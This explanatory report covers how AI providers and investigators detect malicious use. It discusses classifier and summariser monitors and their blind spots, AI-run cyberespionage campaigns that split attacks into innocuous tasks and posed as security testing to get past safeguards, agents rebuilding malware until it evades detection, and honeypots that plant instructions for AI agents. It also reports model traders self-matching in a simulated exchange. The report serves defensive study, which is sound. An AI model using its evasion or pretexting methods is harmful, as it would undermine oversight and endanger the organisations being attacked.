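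Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Sumers and colleagues withheld the exact prompt for their summariser to make attacks on it harder, and a published list of triggers would be most useful to people trying to avoid them. Secrecy about error rates is harder to justify, because a provider could publish the precision of its flags, or the share of bans that began with an automated alert, without revealing what the detectors look for.

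### Can AI monitors be trusted?

AI monitors can check far more conversations than human reviewers can, and they are also fast and can read many languages. A classifier can stop an answer halfway through a sentence, which no human reviewer could do. In the Cambodian scam, ChatGPT translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A language model can read that conversation directly, while a human reviewer would have needed to know both languages. However, a monitor may judge poorly even in languages it can read. Clio revealed that Anthropic's classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when the user had asked for a translation.

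A monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to summarise what people do with Claude. If Claude mistakes part of an attack for routine office work and helps with it, a summariser built on the same model may make the same mistake.

There are two good replies to this. First, the summariser has more information than the original model, because it can look at hundreds of interactions rather than one. Second, providers can combine detectors that work differently, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Both should help, but a provider still wouldn't know how many cases get past all of its monitors. Finding out would require people to check a random sample of accounts that nothing had flagged. Malicious accounts are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous, and Sumers and colleagues were reluctant to have people read unflagged traffic at all,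 because of privacy.

Users can also manipulate a monitor, because they write the text it reads. A language model used as a monitor may treat part of that text as an instruction. Keeping the monitor's prompt secret helps somewhat. Probes are less vulnerable to this because they calculate a score from the model's activations and don't follow instructions, though those activations still depend on what the user writes. Payment records and connection times don't depend on the wording, so they are a useful cross-check, even though they are weak evidence alone.

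Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because the methods that catch patterns work by keeping and comparing what people write. Banks, law firms and hospitals hold information that outsiders may not be allowed to see. Storing the data with the customer addresses much of this concern, but it leaves the customer to act on a flag. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank that learns someone has stolen its API key or that an employee is misusing the model has good reason to respond. But if the customer's managers were responsible for the misuse, they would be the ones warned. Anthropic designed the scheme with large, mostly regulated companies, where this is less likely than at an unknown start-up.

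OpenAI avoids that problem because it receives a signal itself and can act against the account. But its staff can't open the conversation to check whether the signal was a false alarm, so an innocent customer may have to hand over the private material to show it did nothing wrong. OpenAI's central claim is that the system traces patterns while nobody at the company reads the content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check this claim until OpenAI published the technical paper it had promised for September.

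These arrangements are also available only to organisations. Someone with a personal Claude account can delete a conversation, which Anthropic removes from its back-end storage within 30 days, but can't keep the data on their own server and have the warnings sent to them.

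## What do human investigators find that automated monitoring misses?

Human investigators can connect an AI account with people, payments and events that never appear in the provider's logs. A request to summarise the day's newspapers would not trigger an automated monitor, but an investigator would find it suspicious if they knew that the customer worked for a Russian intelligence network. Such information comes from tips, interviews and public records. Gathering it is slow, so investigators can look into only a few operations at a time.

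### From a lead to an operator

Many investigations begin with something another organisation noticed. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodia-based scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. Operators also reveal their identities or activities in what they tell the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a much wider set of covert operations. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations from Anthropic, but repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs.

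Investigators then look for anything else that shares a server, a domain registration, an email address or an invented name with the first account. Anthropic tied about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one account partly because they all ran behind a single hosting deployment. A shared hosting company alone would have been weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated sites can use the same one.

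A provider can also search the web for text its model wrote. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's output word for word. Identical paragraphs are unlikely to be a coincidence, but similar headlines may come from a shared press release. A provider can't use text matching to measure how much of an outlet's work comes from AI, because it can search only for text it already has. Anthropic could not say what share of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude.

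Attribution, or working out who is responsible, needs separate evidence that an account belongs to a certain person, that the person works for a certain organisation, and that the organisation acts for a certain sponsor. Anthropic had "high confidence" that four accounts were supplying Russian state media, which is a judgement about the evidence, not a measured probability. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, a political party. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid him, and an enthusiastic supporter would have written much the same things.

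Investigators used to suspect a government when an attack required many skilled people. Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of government involvement, because one person with AI can now do a team's work.

### The radio station in Bangui

Barely a tenth of people in the Central African Republic have internet access, and almost two-thirds can't read (Peruchon, 2024, *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*). Radio therefore matters a great deal there, and radio propaganda leaves fewer traces online than propaganda on social media. Journalists had long linked one station in the capital, Radio Lengo Songo, to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

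In February 2026 a group of news organisations published findings from 76 leaked documents belonging to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over. Peruchon and Layan (2026), in *Propaganda Machine*, describe how the group authenticated the documents by comparing them with earlier investigations and public sources and by consulting European security officials. A budget for May 2024 set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run the station. The documents may still contain false claims, because Politology's staff habitually exaggerated their successes.

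One member of the group was INPACT, which runs the All Eyes on Wagner project (AEOW). In May, INPACT/AEOW's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) identified Politology's media manager in the country, using social media, administrative records and interviews. INPACT/AEOW then obtained April and May invoices for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, each costing a little over €20 a month. In *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), it explains how it traced the invoices to the same man. The billing address was in a Madrid building with holiday flats, but one email address contained a pun on the poet Rimbaud that he had also used as a pen name.

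One of the invoices also had the name of a man who had recently worked at the French embassy in Bangui. Media outlets tied to Politology had been running a smear campaign against him. A payment system would have treated his name as an ordinary Western name, but INPACT/AEOW's researchers recognised it because they had been following the campaign.

The outsiders knew who the customer was, but they didn't know what he had typed and had no right to inspect the companies' logs. When they shared their evidence, OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. The users had mostly translated text, summarised press coverage and done online research. Anthropic confirmed only that it had received the information and was investigating.

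Anthropic published its findings in September under the label GTG-04001 (GTG is short for Generative Threat Group, its term for people who misuse AI). It credits a tip from INPACT/AEOW but does not say what the tip contained or name the operator. It describes him as Politology's local media coordinator, which fits the man on the invoices.

The provider's records showed activity that the outsiders could not see. The operator used Claude every day to write material for the station, explicitly telling it to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to remove formatting typical of AI text. He had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". He also used it to score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, he kept the criteria but gave them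 neutral names. Other work included tracking opposition politicians and forging gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. INPACT/AEOW had already documented the danger of such accusations. In May 2024 Wagner men seized a Belgian-Portuguese aid consultant, and Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph under a headline calling him an American spy. He says his captors beat him and handcuffed his wrist to his ankle for two days. He spent almost two years in detention.

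Automated monitoring might well have flagged this account without the tip if it had summarised the account as a whole. Most of the articles looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, but the loyalty contracts and forged documents did not. Anthropic does not say whether any of its systems had flagged the account, though its internal detections did find the four accounts supplying Russian state media. The ChatGPT accounts are better evidence that automated monitoring misses some misuse, because translation and press summaries, as INPACT/AEOW points out, would not immediately trigger any safeguard.

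The attribution also depends heavily on one group. Anthropic writes that the outsiders' reporting "independently confirmed" the identities of the people involved, but the same organisation supplied the tip, so a mistake it made could have affected both the tip and the confirmation. The contracts and scripts in the account are separate evidence of what the operation was doing, though not necessarily of who was doing it.

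After removing the account, Anthropic built automated detectors from the operation's "behavioral signatures", which it has not published. A detector could sensibly look for the templates and standing instructions the operator reused, since these stay the same while the news changes. Such a detector should help if the same people return under another name, but it may do little against a propagandist with different habits. Anthropic gave no figure for how many similar accounts it had caught.

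Exposure had political effects as well. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports that a Central African opposition group called for an official inquiry. Exposure also makes operators more careful. INPACT/AEOW's *Breached* (2026) describes internal memos from March and May 2026, written after the first leak and later leaked themselves, in which Politology restricted its staff's access to AI, told them to remove identifying details from their prompts and decided to run models on its own hardware, where no provider could monitor their use. But someone was still paying for ChatGPT and Claude that spring.

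### Whistleblowers and decoys

Some of the earliest inside evidence about Politology came from Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist who worked for it from 2019 to 2022. Each morning he reviewed press coverage of the Russians and the government, then wrote articles rebutting the critics. Newspapers printed these for money without naming the sponsor. The ChatGPT accounts were later used for some of the same work. Yalike gave Peruchon's organisation, Forbidden Stories, a hard drive containing dozens of articles and his correspondence with his handlers. He had also photographed a handler he knew only as "Micha", and reporters identified the man by comparing the pictures with others on the Russian embassy's Facebook page.

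A whistleblower can reveal motives and the names of superiors that a classifier cannot reliably infer from a press summary. But Yalike had taken part in the deception and had reasons to play down his role, so the messages and recordings are stronger evidence than his word alone.

He also risked his life. When his handlers suspected him of leaking a story, they drove him into a forest at gunpoint and threatened to kill him. He eventually escaped across a river by canoe. Forbidden Stories first interviewed him in November 2022 and published his account two years later. Intelligence Online's *L'intrigante note de la DGPN visant un repenti de la milice russe* (2026) reports that his asylum claim failed in April 2026, even though the French president's office had arranged his evacuation. Reporters face danger as well. In 2018, unidentified attackers murdered three Russian journalists who were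 investigating Wagner in the Central African Republic.

Insiders at AI companies can also reveal problems, but these often concern the companies' own conduct. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, keeps a list of revelations that includes press reports that Meta's rules had allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with children. Such a disclosure can change a company's policy, but it does not lead investigators to a malicious customer.

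A watchdog can also set up a decoy, such as a server full of worthless files or a fake dating profile of a pensioner. Few honest people would contact one, so malicious actors make up a much larger share of its visitors than of ordinary accounts. If half the visitors were malicious, the first check in the earlier example of 10 million accounts would have a precision of 99.9% instead of just under 1%.

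However, decoys mainly catch offenders who search widely for targets, and a message to a fake pensioner doesn't reveal whether a person or a program wrote it. A decoy would not have helped in Bangui, where the operator wanted to reach radio listeners.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect cases that somebody has already found and made public. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions and its editors' own research. Under its editorial guide, an incident is the underlying event and a report is evidence of it, so ten newspaper stories about one deepfake should normally produce a single entry.

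Entries in the AI Incident Database still vary widely in scope. One covers an investment scam network with 15,500 web domains, another covers a Florida couple whom scammers asked to pay a vet's bill for their missing puppy, and a third covers an entire Anthropic report describing several kinds of misuse.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026. Many are unrelated to malicious deployment, such as the 18 that involve robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems and the 19 that involve problems like invented citations in court filings. Of the 25 entries on political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

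Atherton's roundup for the previous three months, which included searches of Balkan media, had 109 entries. The rise to 148 may therefore reflect the editors' work more than AI misuse. The Kosovo search also suggests how much the database may be missing in countries whose media nobody has searched as thoroughly.

The OECD builds its monitor from a large database of news articles. In July 2026 the monitor listed about 16,400 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database had recorded by then. Some entries involve no malicious use, such as *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026), which concerns code that Anthropic published by accident.

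Incident counts based on press coverage measure attention as well as harm. A celebrity deepfake may attract dozens of articles, while the counts miss any fraud that nobody reports. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news, and we can't tell from either trend whether harm is rising. The counts can also make a company that investigates misuse and publishes the results look worse than one that stays silent. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry for the Chinese campaign about data centres that OpenAI exposed in June.

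### Investigators' own use of AI

Investigators now use AI for some of this work. The OECD's monitor, for instance, uses it to summarise incidents. When operators in a Malaysian election campaign produced dossiers accusing named people of wrongdoing, Anthropic's model searched for evidence supporting the allegations and found none. An unsuccessful search gives an investigator a reason to distrust a dossier, but it doesn't prove the allegations false, since the evidence may be offline or in a source the model can't reach.

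AI could also have reduced the work involved in the Central African investigation. The first leak was 1,431 pages in Russian, which a language model can translate and search far faster than a reporter can. A model could probably have helped trace the email addresses too.

Faster investigations can also spread mistakes faster. Atherton lists an allegation that an AI-assisted threat report by Koi Security, a cybersecurity company, led to MeetingTV's domains being blocked. A person should therefore check the original evidence before a watchdog bans a customer or names a suspect, especially when other companies are likely to act on its conclusion without repeating the investigation.

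People also have to win the trust of sources and decide what is safe to publish. Yalike talked to reporters for hours in a Johannesburg hotel room more than a year before he escaped. An AI could have analysed his hard drive, but his safety depended on the reporters keeping his identity secret until he was out of the country.

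## How can an AI-run cyberattack be recognised?

An AI-run cyberattack leaves evidence in the records of the provider whose model runs it and on the network under attack. A person picks the target, and an AI agent does most of the rest, including scanning the target's computers, looking for weak points, trying stolen passwords and copying data.

The provider sees the instructions and usually the result of each step. The organisation under attack sees logins, commands, new files and connections to outside addresses. It can't easily tell what produced them, because a command looks the same whether a person typed it, a script ran it or a language model chose it.

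Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues argue in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (2026) that neither the model provider nor the network's owner can reliably detect an AI-run cyberattack alone. They expect attackers to divide the work among several models, so that each provider sees only part of it. In one campaign they cite, attackers used DeepSeek, an open-weight model, to scout targets and Claude for the harder steps.

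### Signatures and behaviour

Security software on a network works in two main ways. The first, signature detection, looks for things known from earlier attacks, such as a web address, a sequence of bytes or a file's hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. Signatures cause few false alarms because an innocent file almost never has the same hash as known malware. Defenders can also share signatures, so one victim's discovery can protect others.

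Behaviour detection can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. The software learns what is normal for an account or a computer and flags departures from it. Suppose an accountant's account usually logs in from one laptop during office hours, but one night it logs in from a new device, lists every server and copies 40,000 emails. The account may have permission to do each of these things, but the sequence is unusual. This approach has worked against attackers who use the victim's own software instead of bringing malware, a practice known as living off the land. It also causes more false alarms, because accountants sometimes have legitimate reasons to work late on a new laptop.

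AI makes signatures less useful. Malware that alters its own code existed before language models, but writing it used to take specialist skill, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect it to become standard. They cite PROMPTFLUX, a program documented by Google in 2025, which can use Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour. However, PROMPTFLUX has to contact Gemini to do this, which gives both Google and those monitoring the victim's network a chance to detect it.

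Agents might also evade behaviour detection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect them to vary their methods, keep their activity below the level that sets off an alarm, and blend in with the AI agents that companies use to run their own computer systems, though they acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied how attacking agents behave.

A more hopeful argument is that an attacker has to get through many steps, and the defender has a chance to catch it at each one. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and the defender has an independent 5% chance of noticing each one. The attacker will finish unnoticed about 60% of the time. If the defender's chance rises to 15% per step, that falls to about 20%. Failed attempts give the defender more chances, so at 5% per attempt, an attacker who needs 30 attempts instead of ten will finish unnoticed only about 21% of the time.

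In practice, the chances of detecting each step are not independent, because a defender who misses one step may not be monitoring that computer at all. AI agents can also attack many organisations at once. An attacker with a 20% chance of staying hidden at each of 30 targets would still go unnoticed at about six.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

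The attackers had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate by itself, but Anthropic says the activity eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

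Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, too fast for a person to do by hand. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

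The request rate is good evidence that software was driving the attack, but not that the purpose was malicious, because an honest programmer's agent can work just as fast. The 80–90% figure is less reliable because Anthropic did not explain what it counted as a unit of work, and the figure seems to leave out the work of building the framework. According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. Klein thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

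Several security experts criticised the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (details such as file hashes and internet addresses), and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes these indicators as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

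Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen.

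Without indicators, other defenders could not search their own networks for the group, and outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. The main evidence for the campaign was in logs that only Anthropic had, so the lack of indicators doesn't count against it having happened. The public case for Chinese involvement is weaker. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and working hours of roughly nine to six with weekends off, but said he could not reveal everything.

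### Tools that agents rebuild

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in September 2026, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product stopped flagging it, then prepared it for use. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

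When defenders released a new signature, somebody used to have to spend time rewriting the malware to evade it. If defenders take a day to write and distribute a signature and AI agents take an hour to rebuild the program, the signature is out of date before it arrives. Anthropic argues that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back onto defenders. Signatures still catch old copies of the malware and attackers who don't rebuild theirs. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for GTG-20006, which it had not done for GTG-1002, but those that identify particular files may not have stayed useful for long.

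The group could not change its behaviour as easily, because the rebuilt programs still had to steal information. It exported whole mailboxes, registered its own devices in victims' organisations, and altered the records that direct internet traffic at companies running hotel Wi-Fi, so that guests' devices connected to its servers. Defenders can look for all of these actions even if they don't recognise any of the files involved. Microsoft described the hotel attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account.

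CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic counted the organisations targeted, including some that may have appeared only in the group's plans or early scouting. The group's email espionage platform took mail from at least eight organisations.

### How autonomous, and how quiet?

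In its September 2026 report, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that agent-driven attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The new case involved Russian-speaking hackers who used an AI system called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

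This is consistent with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, whose operators approved the move from scouting to attack and decided what data to take. Klein had said that the earlier campaign was not fully automatic.

Google also found that the new tools were faster but less stealthy and left noisy traces, which helps behaviour detection. So far, these tools look unlike the quiet agents that Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect. However, investigators are more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones, so Google's cases don't rule out quiet agents.

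### A study of 832 banned accounts

Companies publicise cases like these because they are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified these accounts. The study left out other accounts banned in the same period because they lacked enough detail to analyse.

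Each account's activity was summarised and matched to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (goals such as moving through a network) and techniques (ways of achieving them). The accounts' activity yielded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the operator's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them because a zero for one part, such as having no known victim, would have reduced the whole score to zero.

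Most of the 832 operators used Claude to prepare attacks. Two-thirds used it to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a network. A provider may therefore be able to catch many operators before their victims have anything to detect.

Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no technique that was as good a predictor of high risk. The operator's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

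Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous operators better than skill does. They use "orchestration" to mean building software that lets a model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next with little human help.

This is plausible, but the 832 accounts support it less directly than the figures suggest. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across the accounts as they did malware development. Their statistics show that skill is a weak guide to risk, but the case for using orchestration instead depends heavily on GTG-1002. The scoring also gives extra weight to techniques such as lateral movement, which may partly explain why lateral movement is linked to high scores.

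The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of this rise. The bigger limitation is that the study covers only operators Anthropic had caught. It omits anyone who avoided notice or used an open-weight model on their own computer, and those people may well behave differently.

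### Decoys for AI agents

Decoy servers, called honeypots, can attract attackers whom no provider has caught. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, built to detect AI agents. Palisade put servers with a deliberately vulnerable remote login service at ten internet addresses and looked for two signals.

Reworr and Volkov checked whether the visitor followed planted instructions. The login message, some files and the replies to common commands contained text addressed to a language model, such as a request to enter a particular command. An ordinary attack program would not act on the request, but an AI agent might. A curious person might too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type.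 Speed alone would not have identified an AI agent, because most ordinary attack programs reply just as quickly.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of which came from possible AI agents. One of these visitors had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person.

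Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows that the project had found few more agents by December 2025, the last month it covers. By then the servers had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. They had detected 14 potential agents, from only seven internet addresses, and three agents that had shown both signals.

These numbers may understate how common AI-run attacks were. They count attempts rather than attackers, and a single address made more than 156,000 of the attempts. They also leave out any agent that ignored the planted instructions. Reworr and Volkov point out that their servers would miss attackers who go after better-protected targets. GTG-1002's operators, for example, chose their targets themselves and had no reason to visit an unknown server.

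Planted instructions are also becoming less useful because developers train models to resist them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested decoys that don't rely on such instructions. One version withholds fake passwords and keys until the visitor writes a short record explaining a change to the system. Language models word and organise such records differently and include different details, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models.

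In tests with 15 models, this evidence, combined with the agents' own statements about which model they were using, identified the correct model about 90% of the time. Agents told to hide their identity did not reliably name their model, but their writing still helped to identify it. If this works on real attackers, it could help with the observability gap described earlier, because a victim who knew which model was attacking would know which provider to contact.

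However, the classifier can identify only models for which it has samples. An agent may also recognise the decoy and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% without that description.

### Attack or authorised test?

A defender who identifies an AI agent on the network still has to find out whether it is allowed to be there. Penetration testers take the same steps as attackers and often use the same software. GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available testing tools. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of intrusions at machine speed by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks built for penetration testing.

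Providers have trouble telling attackers from legitimate security testers because attackers claim to be testers. In May 2026, Google reported that a hacking group it calls UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, much as GTG-1002 had claimed to be testing defences. A provider usually can't check whether a user has a contract to do such testing, although Anthropic now sends some dual-use work through a programme that verifies security professionals.

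The organisation under attack is better placed to tell an attack from an authorised test, since it should know whether it has hired a tester, when the test will take place and which addresses the traffic will come from. One phone call may be enough to check. This knowledge helps less when an attacker works through trusted systems. SiliconANGLE mentions an attack in which the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

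Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, carry a digital identifier that is hard to forge. An authorised tester could then prove that an agent was theirs. An agent without an identifier would be worth a closer look, but it might belong to a company that had not adopted the scheme.

Most of the signs of an AI-run attack have an innocent explanation:

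| Sign | Where it appears | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several requests a second for hours | Provider's logs | A programmer's coding agent |
| Repeated changes to a program until security software stops flagging it | Provider's logs | An authorised test of that software |
| Rapid scanning, then many login attempts | Victim's network | A penetration test |
| A file with the same hash as known malware | Victim's network | A tester using a real sample; otherwise rare |
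| Export of entire mailboxes | Victim's network | A move to a new email system |

The clearest differences between a test and an attack often appear late. A tester can usually stop after showing that a break-in is possible, but GTG-1002 went on to copy databases, create an account to get back in and sort the stolen data by its intelligence value. A defender who waits for evidence like this will accuse fewer testers, but may have little time to act. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September report in which a criminal took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of AI agents. In less than six hours, the criminal planned and built the operation and used it to steal thousands of login credentials belonging to others.

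## How can market manipulation by trading algorithms be detected?

An exchange records every order, change and cancellation, and which firm sent it. Investigators of a suspicious trade therefore usually know whose account to examine, unlike victims of a cyberattack. Showing why the trader sent the orders is much harder, because honest and manipulative orders can look identical.

### Order books and spoofing

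Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a quantity at a stated price or better, and it stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

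Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time, and earn the difference in price when traders accept both offers. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, and then news breaks that makes the share worth $10.20. If another trader reacts first, that trader can buy at $10.01, and the market maker loses 19 cents a share. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites measurements from the London Stock Exchange showing that traders often race to reach such outdated offers, and that the races last microseconds. Market makers protect themselves by cancelling quickly, so an honest firm may cancel most of its orders.

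Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. Suppose a stock's order book holds buy orders for 2,000 shares and sell orders for 2,000. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares adds buy orders for 6,000, which they plan to cancel. Other traders, many of them programs, respond to the apparent demand by raising their bids from $9.99 to $10.00. The trader sells at the higher price, cancels the buy orders and makes an extra $10. A program can try this thousands of times a day.

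The trick can work because traders treat the balance of waiting orders as a clue to where the price will go. A common measure is:

imbalance = (buy quantity − sell quantity) / (buy quantity + sell quantity)

In the example, the fake orders raise the imbalance from 0 to 0.6. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how well imbalance predicted the prices of five Nasdaq shares on one day in June 2012. For Microsoft, whose spread was usually one cent, the price rose by an average of about a seventh of a cent in the second after an imbalance of 0.6. This is only a correlation, and fake orders may move prices less than genuine ones.

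### Why a cancelled order proves so little

If market makers cancel 95% of their orders and spoofers cancel all of their fake ones, the likelihood ratio for a cancellation is 100/95, or about 1.05. Seeing a cancellation therefore hardly changes the odds that a trader is a spoofer.

A sequence of records is more informative than a single cancellation, though it can still have an innocent explanation:

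| Time | Record for one firm (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Offers to buy 6,000 shares at $9.98 |
| 10:00:01.2 | Sells 1,000 shares at $10.00 |
| 10:00:01.5 | Cancels the offer to buy 6,000 |

Records of a firm placing a large buy order, selling a smaller amount and then cancelling the buy order can result from spoofing or from legitimate trading. A broker might have one client who was selling and another who changed their mind about buying, or a market maker might have cancelled its order because the price of a related share fell. If the same sequence occurred 500 times in a month, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence, especially if the firm's large orders almost never traded and its small orders on the other side often did.

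Comparing how often small and large orders traded helped convict Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, in 2015 in the first criminal trial under the US ban on spoofing. About 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had traded, against 0.08% of his large ones. Prosecutors also had evidence of his intent from the programmer who wrote his software, who testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work as a decoy.

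### Rules, learned detectors and human reviewers

Surveillance software needs the full stream of orders and cancellations, since a list of completed trades leaves out the orders that a spoofer cancels. The simplest software applies fixed rules. Nandi and colleagues wrote four such rules. One raises an alert when a trader places an unusually large order near the best price, trades on the opposite side, and then cancels the large order within three minutes with less than a tenth of it filled. Two others flag the same behaviour spread over several prices or several smaller orders, and the fourth flags self-matches, in which an account trades with itself.

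A learned detector is a classifier that combines many measurements of a trader's behaviour into one score, so nobody has to set a separate limit for each measurement. Its weakness, as with other classifiers, is that there are too few confirmed cases of manipulation to train it on.

After an alert, a human reviewer can look for a reason for the trading that isn't in the order records, such as news at the time or an offsetting position the firm held in another market. The reviewer can ask the firm to explain, and a regulator can demand its emails and computer code. An exchange has only its own order records, so detecting a trader who places misleading orders on one market and profits on another requires combining the records of both.

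Supervisors have begun to automate more of this work. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) announced in early 2026 that it had added an automated search to its system for analysing cryptocurrency trades. The search examines many overlapping periods of trading to find those with possible manipulation, which investigators previously had to identify themselves. The FSS reported that the search found every such period in a set of finished cases, but those cases exclude any manipulation that investigators had missed. In 2025 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) chose surveillance software from Nasdaq that raises alerts automatically and compares activity across markets.

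### Language models as traders

TradeGauntlet, published in November 2026, is a simulated exchange for testing such controls on AI agents. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions in which one of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded on the exchange. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model received the order book and a list of its own open orders, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. In some sessions, a gate checked each order before it reached the market and rejected those that broke certain limits.

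Neither model set off an alert while buying. When they acted as market makers, every alert was for a self-match, in which a model's new order traded with one it had left in the book. Without a gate, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions, or in 2 of 30 with the reminder, and Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions with or without it.

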